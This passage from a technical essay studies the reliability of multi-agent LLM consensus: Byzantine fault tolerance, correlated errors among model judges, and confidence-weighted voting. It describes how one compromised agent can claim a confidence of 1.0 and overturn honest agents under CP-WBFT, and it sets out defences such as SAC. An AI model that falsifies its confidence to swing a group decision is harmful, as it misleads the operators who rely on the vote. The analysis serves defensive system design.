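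### Three grades with a proof behind each

Feldman and Micali introduced graded broadcast, or gradecast, in 1988. One agent, the leader, sends a value to the others, and each agent then outputs a value and a grade of 0, 1 or 2. Zhu, Li and Chen, in *Communication-Efficient and Error-Free Gradecast with Optimal Resilience*, list three requirements:

- If the leader is honest, every honest agent outputs the leader's value with grade 2.
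- Any two honest agents with grades above 0 output the same value.
- The grades of any two honest agents differ by at most 1.

If one honest agent has grade 2, every other honest agent has at least grade 1, so they all hold the same value. Decentralized Thoughts' *Phase-King through the lens of Gradecast* (2022) calls this property "knowledge of agreement". Crusader broadcast, an older definition, lacks it. Honest agents there output either the same value or nothing, so an agent with a value can't tell whether the others have one too (Decentralized Thoughts, *Flavours of Broadcast*, 2019).

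A common way to achieve the three grades works as follows for seven agents, if at most two are faulty and messages arrive on time:

1. The leader sends its value to everyone.
2. Each agent forwards the value it received to everyone.
3. An agent that receives the same value from at least five agents, counting itself, sends everyone a confirmation of that value.
4. An agent with at least five confirmations of a value outputs it with grade 2. Three or four confirmations give grade 1, and fewer give grade 0.

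By the overlap rule, honest agents can't confirm different values. Any five confirmations include at least three from honest agents, who send theirs to everyone. So if one agent counts five, every other agent counts at least three.

Suppose a lying leader announces a transfer limit of €500 to three honest agents and €200 to the other two. With the second liar's help, the leader can get two honest agents to confirm €500. If both liars then send confirmations to only some of the honest agents, those agents count four confirmations and the rest count two. Some honest agents end up with grade 1 and others with grade 0, but none with grade 2.

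| Grade | What an honest agent can conclude | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Every honest agent holds this value | Act on the value |
| 1 | The leader is faulty, but another honest agent may have grade 2 | Keep the value and support no other |
| 0 | The leader is faulty, and no honest agent has grade 2 | Feel free to support another value |

This confidence scale is small, but a proof establishes what each grade means, so nobody has to compare past grades with outcomes. The proof holds only while at most two agents are faulty. An operator also can't rely on one agent's report of grade 2, because that agent may be lying. Three matching reports are enough, since at least one must come from an honest agent.

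### Endorsements that accumulate after a decision

With a third liar, the grades lose their meaning. Xiang, Malkhi and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthened Fault Tolerance in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Replication*, designed decisions that can survive more liars than the group as a whole is built to tolerate. In a group of 3f + 1 agents, a decision withstands x faults once it has this many endorsers:

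endorsers needed = x + f + 1, for x between f and 2f

In the payment group, f is two. If six agents endorse a decision, the overlap rule means that a conflicting decision would need four liars. The table's third column again assumes that each agent is independently faulty 1% of the time.

| Endorsements | Liars the decision withstands | Chance of more liars than that, per million | Silent agents the level allows |
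| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 34 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.002 | 0 |

The method works with protocols that arrange decisions in a chain. Each proposal builds on an earlier one, so a vote for it also supports the proposals before it. A change approved with five votes on Monday can gain the other two when the remaining agents vote for Tuesday's changes. As in Bitcoin, later activity strengthens earlier decisions, but here the level of assurance depends on how many different agents have supported the decision.

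Each vote includes a marker with the number of the latest round in which the agent voted for a proposal that conflicts with its current vote. If an agent voted for a rival proposal in round 8, its later votes don't count as endorsements of a proposal from round 7. Xiang and colleagues give an example in which lying agents get two conflicting decisions to the same strengthened level of assurance when votes lack this marker. The full rule also requires three proposals from consecutive rounds to each have enough endorsers.

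Unlike a larger quorum for everyone, this lets the agents move on after five votes, so two silent agents keep new decisions at the lowest level but don't stop them. Once the network is working normally and enough leaders in a row are honest, a decision takes at most n + 2 rounds, or nine for the payment group, to reach the highest level that the current faults allow. This holds when agents crash, and when they are Byzantine if votes carry a more detailed history than the single marker.

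A decision also keeps its level when conditions later get worse. If a change reached seven endorsements on Monday and an attacker takes over four agents on Tuesday, those agents still can't get a conflicting change to the same level. This is especially useful for irreversible changes. The group could approve a database migration with five votes but wait for six or seven endorsements before starting the irreversible step.

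With three liars, a decision with six endorsements does not rule out a conflicting decision with only five, so a program that acts on five could still release the wrong version. Software that needs only five endorsements could also go live before a migration it depends on, if the migration is waiting for seven. Xiang and colleagues suggest holding back a transaction that conflicts with an earlier one until the earlier one reaches its required level, and the payment group could do the same for dependent changes.

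They tested the method on 100 machines, where f is 33. It had almost no effect on throughput. In one test, however, decisions took about 10 seconds to reach the top level because the slowest machines' votes rarely entered the chain. Making each leader wait slightly longer for votes cut this to about 5 seconds but delayed ordinary decisions by about half a second. In another test, ten machines were so far away that their votes never counted, so decisions could withstand at most 56 faults instead of 66. A level that stops rising can therefore alert an operator to agents that need replacing.

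The group can also make its reports of these levels hard to fake. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding a log of new levels to each proposal before the agents vote on it. A log entry approved by five of the seven payment agents has at least one honest supporter unless all five are lying. Three compromised agents could not put a false level on the operator's dashboard by themselves, as long as the dashboard checks the signatures.

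### Letting each user choose a rule

Different users of the same decision may need different levels of assurance. Flexible BFT, by Malkhi and colleagues, lets each client choose how many votes to wait for and also offers a rule based on how long the client thinks messages take.

In the payment company, an overnight settlement program could use this timing rule. It would wait until five agents report that they saw no conflicting proposal and no change of leader for twice the maximum message delay. The first delay gives the proposal time to reach every honest agent, and the second gives any conflicting vote time to come back. The rule tolerates four lying agents, the same number as seven endorsements would, but needs reports from only five agents. It no longer gives this protection if a message takes longer than the maximum the client assumed.

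Any two clients whose beliefs are correct reach the same decisions, even if their rules differ. A client that underestimated the number of liars may accept a change that the group later reverses. It can then apply a stricter rule to the existing votes, without asking the agents to vote again. Sometimes a client can't get enough votes to be safe. For example, if three agents lie and two are silent, it needs six votes but can get only five, so it has to use the timing rule or wait.

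When each client makes its own trade-off, those with little to lose from a reversal can avoid the stalls that a larger quorum for everyone would cause. Letting clients choose is less useful for releasing changes, because a live change affects every customer, whatever rule any one client prefers. The operator should set the rule for each class of change and leave the choice to clients only where a mistake would affect nobody else.

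Flexible BFT can provide the same levels of assurance as strengthened fault tolerance, but it needs more messages to collect the extra votes. In the chained protocol that Xiang and colleagues use, the number of messages per decision would grow with the square of the group's size instead of in proportion to it. The difference matters for 100 machines but hardly for seven, so the payment group can choose whichever method is easier to build and check.

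### A secure decision can still be wrong

All these levels measure how likely a decision is to stand, not whether it was right, so even the migration that mishandled Japanese yen could reach the top level. Consensus protocols have a requirement called validity, but it connects the decision only to what the agents proposed. In the strong form that Danezis and colleagues use, if every honest agent proposes the same value, the group must not decide on any other, even if that value is a mistake. Similarly, *Consensus learning* (2024) calculates the chance that Slush, the simplest Snow protocol, ends on each colour from the number of participants who start with it, regardless of which colour is better.

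Later endorsements in strengthened fault tolerance are easy to misread as reviews. An agent that votes for Tuesday's fraud rule also endorses Monday's migration, even if it never examined the migration. Going from five endorsements to seven protects the migration from two more liars but adds no evidence that the migration is safe for customers. If the company wants seven reviews, it has to ask the other two agents to review the migration and record their answers separately. The operator's dashboard should describe the top level as "withstands four liars", because "approved by seven of seven" would suggest reviews that may not have happened.

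## What is agreement worth when agents make the same mistakes?

Suppose the payment company asks all seven agents to review a database migration, and all seven approve it. If each agent judges independently and is right 90% of the time, the migration is almost certainly sound. But if the agents run on the same model or learned from much the same text, they may make the same mistakes, and seven approvals may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The approval rates calculated earlier for each quorum size assumed independent judgment, so they may overstate the group's safety.

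A common-cause error is an error that several agents make because they share a model, data, prompt or input. It involves no lying or crashing, so a limit on the number of faulty agents doesn't cover it.

### Counting effective votes

Statisticians can convert a panel of correlated voters into the number of independent voters that would carry as much information. Score each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' scores, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If one agent's score has variance v, the average score of k agents has this variance:

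v/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The term in brackets appears because each agent's errors are correlated with those of the k − 1 others. For n independent agents, the variance would be v/n. Setting this equal to the variance for the k correlated agents and solving for n gives the number of effective votes.

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As a panel adds agents, the number of independent votes it is worth approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The ceiling is ten votes at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.5 votes at 0.4.

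*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391.

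9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with about 99.98% if their errors had been independent.

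Some of this reflects the task, because the majority view of a hundred people is not always the only defensible answer. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimated that ten people drawn from the same annotators would be worth 5.8 votes. Rewording the prompt made no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

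### Stronger models share more of their mistakes

Kohli's models are no longer the newest, but the evidence so far suggests that better models' mistakes are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of this agreement would also appear among people, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

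Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the measurement with GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each model correctly picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but the models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models barely changed the correlation among the frontier models, and the experiment did not identify its cause.

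The same limit applies to larger panels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used three tasks from the same family as Kohli's, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
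| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 0.43–0.49 (implied by the formula) | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same 6 and 5 weaker open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A panel with more effective votes is not always better. The three frontier models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. The formula measures how much the panel's errors overlap, and even poor judges can make errors that hardly overlap.

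### A floor that no quorum removes

The operator mainly needs to know how often a bad change will get enough endorsements to meet the quorum. Suppose each of the seven agents wrongly endorses 10% of bad changes. If they err independently, about 0.018% of bad changes will get five or more endorsements.

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

Now suppose that 2 of those 10 percentage points are common-cause errors, meaning that 2% of bad changes mislead all seven agents at once. On the other 98%, each agent errs independently about 8.2% of the time, so its overall error rate stays at 10%.

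0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000066 ≈ 0.0201

The group now approves about 2% of bad changes, over 100 times as many as before. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each is still wrong 10% of the time.

| Quorum out of 7 | Bad changes approved, independent errors | Bad changes approved, 2 points in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.27% | 2.12% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.01% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 2.00% |
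| 7 | 0.00001% | 2.00% |

Raising the quorum reduces only the errors that agents make independently. Shared errors keep the error rate at 2% or higher even with a unanimity requirement, which would also block roughly half of all good changes.

A common part of this size is plausible, since it corresponds to an average correlation of 0.18, lower than any in the table of judge panels. All nine models gave the same wrong answer on 29 of Kohli's 1,000 items (2.9%), though they also erred about three times as often as the payment agents in this example.

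The floor also limits how much the operator can learn from a unanimous vote. Suppose one in ten proposed changes is bad, and the agents wrongly reject good changes in the same pattern as they wrongly approve bad ones. After one agent endorses a change, the chance that it is bad is about 1 in 82. Seven independent endorsements would reduce that chance to 1 in 43 million. With the common part included, seven endorsements reduce it only to about 1 in 240, roughly a third of the risk after one endorsement.

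In this model, a 6–1 vote is far more reassuring than a 7–0 vote, because the common cause always misleads every agent and a single dissent therefore rules it out. But on Kohli's real panel, the judges were right on 90.9% of unanimous items and only 63.1% of the others, so an operator should still treat dissent as a warning.

### Average correlation can hide joint failures

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail on the same question. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok-4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Any method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of those problems.

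Correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.1–2.3%. Based on 17 joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, which is still above the prediction. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 programming problems.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the joint failure rate of three or more models. For example, suppose two panels each have three agents, and each agent is wrong half the time. The number of wrong agents is always odd in the first panel and always even in the second, and each panel's four possible error patterns are equally common. Any two agents in the same panel have uncorrelated errors, so the formula gives both panels three effective votes. Yet all three agents are wrong in 25% of cases in the first panel and never in the second. The majority is wrong in 25% of cases in the first panel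 and 75% in the second.

Hossain and colleagues found a less artificial version of the problem, in which concentrating errors in a small group of judges could lower the average correlation while making majority decisions less reliable. Average correlation can help identify an overrated panel, but a low value doesn't prove that a panel is reliable. The payment company should therefore count directly how often five or more of its agents approve the same bad change.

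Whether models appear to share a mistake also depends on the form of the question. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen gave models 79 questions from the same benchmark without the answer options, there were ten that no model answered correctly. With 52 models choosing from listed options, at least one will usually guess the right one. A vote to approve or reject a change has only two options, so an agent that dissents has not necessarily understood what was wrong with the change.

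### Separate programs with the same bug

Engineers tried to make programs fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written by students at two universities and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

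In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five coding tools, running models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus, wrote versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases, and Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

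Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Several versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions from several tools.

Voting still helped. Single versions failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But one version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-version average. The other 47 averaged about 173. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the errors peculiar to one version, but not those caused by a shared bug.

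In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%.

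### Correlation hurts a vote but helps a chain

Shared errors have the opposite effect when every step has to succeed. Suppose a change must pass through seven steps, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the steps fail independently, all seven succeed 47.8% of the time. If 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a common cause that makes all seven fail together, all seven succeed 54.0% of the time, because the failures overlap and ruin fewer changes.

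When two steps have fixed failure rates, the chance that at least one fails plus the chance that both fail equals the sum of those rates. Positive correlation therefore makes it more likely that both fail and, by the same amount, less likely that at least one does. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves the general result.

| Two steps, each failing 5% of the time | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
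| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.7% |

An engineer who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the reliability of a chain of required steps and overestimate that of a group of backups. In this example, the error is small for the chain but almost sevenfold for the backups.

Two steps form a chain when both have to be right, as when one agent converts exchange rates and another schedules the release. The second step is a backup when its job is to catch the first agent's mistakes. A bad change then gets through only if both agents fail, which is more likely when they tend to make the same mistakes. Most review steps are backups, even when a diagram shows them in sequence.

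For a chain, the engineer can avoid assuming independence by adding up the failure rates, as in the lower bound for three layers of checks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) develops a tighter certificate for pipelines of agents, also without assuming independence. For a vote, the safest course is to measure how often the agents fail together on changes whose faults the company already knows.

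### The honest quorum problem

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) add these shared errors to the theory of Byzantine faults. The problem arises when agents follow the protocol perfectly but approve a change that breaks the application's rules. Each agent answers on time, signs its vote and never contradicts itself. He and Yu call such an agent's wrong judgment an epistemic fault, a fault in what the agent believes.

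They propose two measures, each tied to an acceptable level of risk. The first, e, is the smallest number for which the chance that more than e honest agents wrongly endorse a bad change is at most δ. The second, u, is the corresponding number of honest agents whose support for a good change is missing, because they reject it, abstain or run out of time. With N agents, a quorum of q and at most f liars, the group needs to meet three conditions:

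- q > f + e, so that liars and mistaken agents together cannot approve a bad change.
- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting changes cannot both pass, as in the overlap rule.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that good changes still pass if the liars stay silent.

With seven agents, two possible liars and a quorum of five, the system can tolerate at most two mistaken endorsements from honest agents (e ≤ 2) and no mistaken objections (u = 0). If both liars stay silent, one honest agent that wrongly objects can block a good change. Nine agents with a quorum of six would allow for one such objector and up to three mistaken endorsements.

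The running example shows how a common cause affects e. The figures in the table are averages over all bad changes, assuming that none of the seven agents lies.

| Acceptable risk, δ | e with independent errors | e with 2 points in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 7 |

The two groups look identical at a risk of 5%, but at 1%, even a unanimous vote of all seven agents isn't enough for the group with shared errors. More generally, as He and Yu prove, if one event can mislead enough agents to form a quorum, the chance of approving a bad change is at least the chance of that event, however many copies of those agents the company adds.

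Their first condition also suggests designing the panel so that any shared cause of error affects too few agents to complete a quorum, because the vote can then stop the error. With a quorum of five and two possible liars, no more than two honest agents should depend on the same model, tool or data source. Seven agents would then need at least four models, and those models would have to make different mistakes.

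Estimating e takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of bad changes fool a quorum, the company would have to test the group on about 300 known bad changes with no wrong approvals. For 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. He and Yu recommend that the estimate typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if any model changes, so a team would have to keep producing fresh test cases. An average over ordinary changes also gives little protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare change that fools every agent.

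### Which differences between agents help

He and Yu count diversity only if it measurably lowers e or u. The evidence supports that caution. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

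Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may still bring little benefit. If two agents accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at this rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two agents each err 10% of the time, replacing one with an equally accurate but less similar agent might reduce the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, which would lower the rate of shared mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the replacement errs 15% of the time, the rate is 4.3%, so the change doesn't help. Gorbett and colleagues measured shared mistakes by reading judgments from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. When the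 judgments were read with another method, shared mistakes rose slightly.

The most promising approach is to choose agents of similar quality whose errors differ. When Chen combined models of matched accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Groups of unequal models usually did worse than their best member because weaker models outvoted it. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced up to two members with lower-ranked ones, which made the panels more diverse and improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored these panels on the same questions, so part of the gain may be luck.

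Different models sometimes fail separately. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a system in which voting masked 36 of 37 failures by single agents. Two agents never failed on the same run, although about three such cases would be expected if failures were independent. However, the failures involved only a few of the seven chemical substances tested, and the paper puts the probability of seeing no overlap by chance at 4 in 7.

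Changing the type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places. Possible reasons include shared habits from training and conventions missing from the instructions. Adding more models would not supply the missing conventions. Ron and colleagues similarly traced some failures to an ambiguous rule for comparing angles, and a clearer specification would have prevented those failures. A payment company may prevent more shared mistakes about Japanese yen by stating each currency's smallest unit in its specification than by adding three agents.

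Shared evidence is probably the most neglected source of common errors. He and Yu require every agent to judge the same evidence package, so all the votes concern the same change, but one misleading summary can reach all seven agents. The payment group could keep a common identifier for the change but divide the investigation. Two agents might read the code, two might run the migration on a copy of yesterday's payments, and the others might compare account totals or look for similar changes that failed before. The judge studies gave every model the same material, so they don't show how much this would help. Dividing the investigation would also make individual votes harder to interpret, since an agent that checked only account totals has not assessed the code.

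Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that takes little effort and needs no known answers. The company can ask each agent separately whether a migration is reversible and whether it is irreversible. If two agents say yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. The test misses agents that are wrong without contradicting themselves, and those become more common as models become more consistent. Finding no shared contradiction therefore shouldn't raise the group's assurance level, but a contradiction shared by several agents is a good reason to lower it.

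## Can a group rely on the confidence its agents report?

Under a quorum rule, the vote of an agent that is 55% sure of a change counts the same as the vote of one that is 99% sure. If the payment group's seven votes carry only as much information as two or three independent ones, the operator could use more detail about each vote. The agents' stated confidence might provide that detail if they report it honestly and it matches how often they are right.

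### Why a stall is safer than a wrong agreement

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of language models play a game with nothing at stake. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents propose a number, give a reason, read each other's messages and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. A consensus is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

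Without any adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). A prompt that mentioned possible malicious agents, when there were none, lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were timeouts. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, valid consensus became rarer, but the groups seldom settled on an invalid result.

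These were small models from one family facing one style of attack, so the percentages are probably weak evidence about the strongest current models. The task is trivial for ordinary software. If all agents are honest and every message arrives, they can agree in one round by adopting the lowest number proposed. The payment group should therefore leave vote counting to a conventional protocol and ask the models only to judge the change.

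Like a deliberate halt, a stall is easy to notice and leaves the existing configuration in place. A timer can alert the operator without anyone knowing which agent failed or what the right decision was. Detecting a wrong agreement requires evidence about the change itself, which may appear only after thousands of customers have been charged. Except for urgent repairs, a group should therefore use confidence so that a false report causes a stall rather than a wrong approval.

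### Weighting votes by confidence

The most obvious way to use confidence is to give more influence to agents that are surer of their answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voting method, CP-WBFT, that does this. It can measure confidence in two ways. The prompt-based probe asks the agent to give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its answer. The hidden-state probe averages the model's internal activity over the whole answer and feeds the result to a small classifier trained on answers known to be right or wrong.

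Each agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own. Finally, the group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were faulty. With the hidden-state probe, the group answered every question correctly, both in mathematics and in a test of safety judgments. When all the agents could talk to each other, the number with the right answer rose from one to seven. With the prompt-based probe, the group was right on 90–100% of the mathematics questions but only 20–40% of the safety questions.

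Six faulty agents out of seven is far beyond the classical limit of two, but the faults here were milder. The faulty agents were weaker models that gave wrong answers but did not lie about their confidence. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong. The hidden-state result therefore shows that a classifier could find the one good answer among seven on ten selected questions per task.

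A lying agent can easily exploit the averaging rule. Suppose six payment agents reject a change with confidence 0.95, and one compromised agent approves it with a claimed confidence of 1.0. Approval wins with a single supporter because its average confidence is higher. In fact, the six honest agents would already have switched to approval in the previous step.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On commonsense questions, with all agents connected to each other, average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. That average includes the adversary, which was always wrong. The honest agents' average accuracy fell from about 80% to 17%.

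The hidden-state probe is harder to fool if the payment company runs all the models itself, because the company can then compute the score without asking the agent. The company can't do this for a model it reaches only through a supplier's interface, and an attacker who controls the machine can still falsify the score.

### Letting the receiver do the scoring

Lee and colleagues' own method, self-anchored consensus (SAC), ignores whatever confidence the sender claims. The designer chooses a number F, the most unreliable neighbours any agent is expected to have, and the agents follow these steps:

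1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer, without a score, to its neighbours.
3. It scores every answer it receives by asking its own model to check whether the answer is correct.
4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the lowest F, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It writes a new answer using the ones it kept, or stays with its old one, and the process repeats.

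Discarding messages could split the agents into parts that no longer hear from each other, so the network needs enough links. Lee and colleagues use a condition called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If seven agents are all connected to each other, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside, so the network is 4-robust. Seven agents in a line are only 1-robust, because if the line is split into two groups, only one link joins them.

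In an (F + 1)-robust network, at least one agent's information can still reach everyone after every agent has ignored F neighbours. Seven fully connected agents form a 4-robust network, so they can use F = 3. That limit includes honest agents that are wrong as well as agents that lie.

The table gives average accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion in fully connected groups of seven. Each group had one adversary, except those in the last row, which had three.

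| Questions | Honest agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark | Two small Qwen models | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| HMMT-25, competition problems | GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

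The samples behind the first row are small. After SAC, the majority of agents was right on 25 of the 30 commonsense questions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 93%. Differences of a few points between versions of SAC could therefore be due to chance. The collapse of CP-WBFT is much too large to be chance, and it recurs in the larger tests.

The last row also gives a reason to avoid discussion. All four honest agents solved every competition problem before they read any messages. Four out of seven is a majority, so a simple majority vote at that point would have been right every time. After discussion under SAC, the honest agents were right on 93% of the problems, so SAC limited the damage that the adversaries did but didn't prevent it. Discussion helped on MATH-500, where the honest agents had more to learn from each other. However, six rounds of discussion among seven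 agents take 91 model calls, compared with seven for a vote.

SAC guarantees only that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high, by that agent's own scoring, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. An agent that treats yen as having cents may give a faulty migration plan a high score and discard the one correct objection. Lee and colleagues name overconfident scorers as a main weakness, and errors that several agents share would make it worse. They also tested only an adversary that replayed a weak model's answers, whereas an attacker on a payment system would write persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

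The payment group can avoid much of this risk by recording every vote before any discussion and using stated confidence only to delay changes. Low confidence could delay a change that has five endorsements, but high confidence could never replace a missing endorsement. A lying agent would then gain nothing by claiming certainty. It could still cause delays by claiming doubt, so the group might require three agents to report doubt before it delays a change. If at most two agents lie, at least one of those three reports is honest.

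### Measuring whether confidence is any good

An agent can report its confidence honestly and still misjudge how often it is right. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, engineers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 8 points.

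0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) points out a large gap in this measure. If 90% of all proposed changes are good, an agent that answers "90%" every time without reading anything is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the operator find the bad 10%.

A proper scoring rule is a score that an agent can optimise only by reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is:

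p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when c equals p. The second term depends on how predictable the case is. An agent that can separate safe changes from doubtful ones has p close to 1 for most changes, so its second term is smaller on average than that of an agent that treats all changes alike.

Another measure, AUROC, depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares four imaginary agents that each judge 900 out of 1,000 changes correctly.

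| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Always 99% | 9 points | 0.098 | 0.50 |
| 99% on 800 changes (99% right), 54% on the rest (54% right) | 0 | 0.058 | 0.90 |
| 99% on the same 800, 90% on the rest | 7 points | 0.084 | 0.90 |

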